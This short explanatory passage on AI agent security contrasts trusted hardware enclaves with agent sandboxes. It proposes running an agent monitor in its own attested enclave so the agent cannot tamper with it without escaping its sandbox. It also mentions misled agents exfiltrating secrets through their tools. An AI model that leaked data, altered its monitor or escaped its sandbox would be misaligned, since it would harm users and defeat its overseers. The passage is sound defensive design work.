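Trusted hardware mainly protects the contents of an enclave from the machine's operator, whereas an agent sandbox is meant to protect the host and other machines from the code inside. Forough and colleagues note that a TEE will faithfully run an agent with a harmful goal and doesn't stop a misled agent from sending secrets out through its own tools.

The two aims can also conflict. AEGIS needs a trusted host that can watch the agent, while an enclave is designed to keep the host from seeing inside. Companies that tried Cowork had a similar problem when its virtual machine blocked their security software. One solution is to put the monitor in its own enclave. The hardware could then attest to the monitor, and the agent couldn't alter the monitor without first breaking out of its sandbox.

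Which protection matters more depends on who owns the machine. A developer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop already has to trust the laptop, so she mainly needs to keep the agent inside its sandbox. A hospital that sends patient records to an agent in someone else's cloud needs protection from the cloud's operator too. A signed report would give the hospital evidence it couldn't collect itself.
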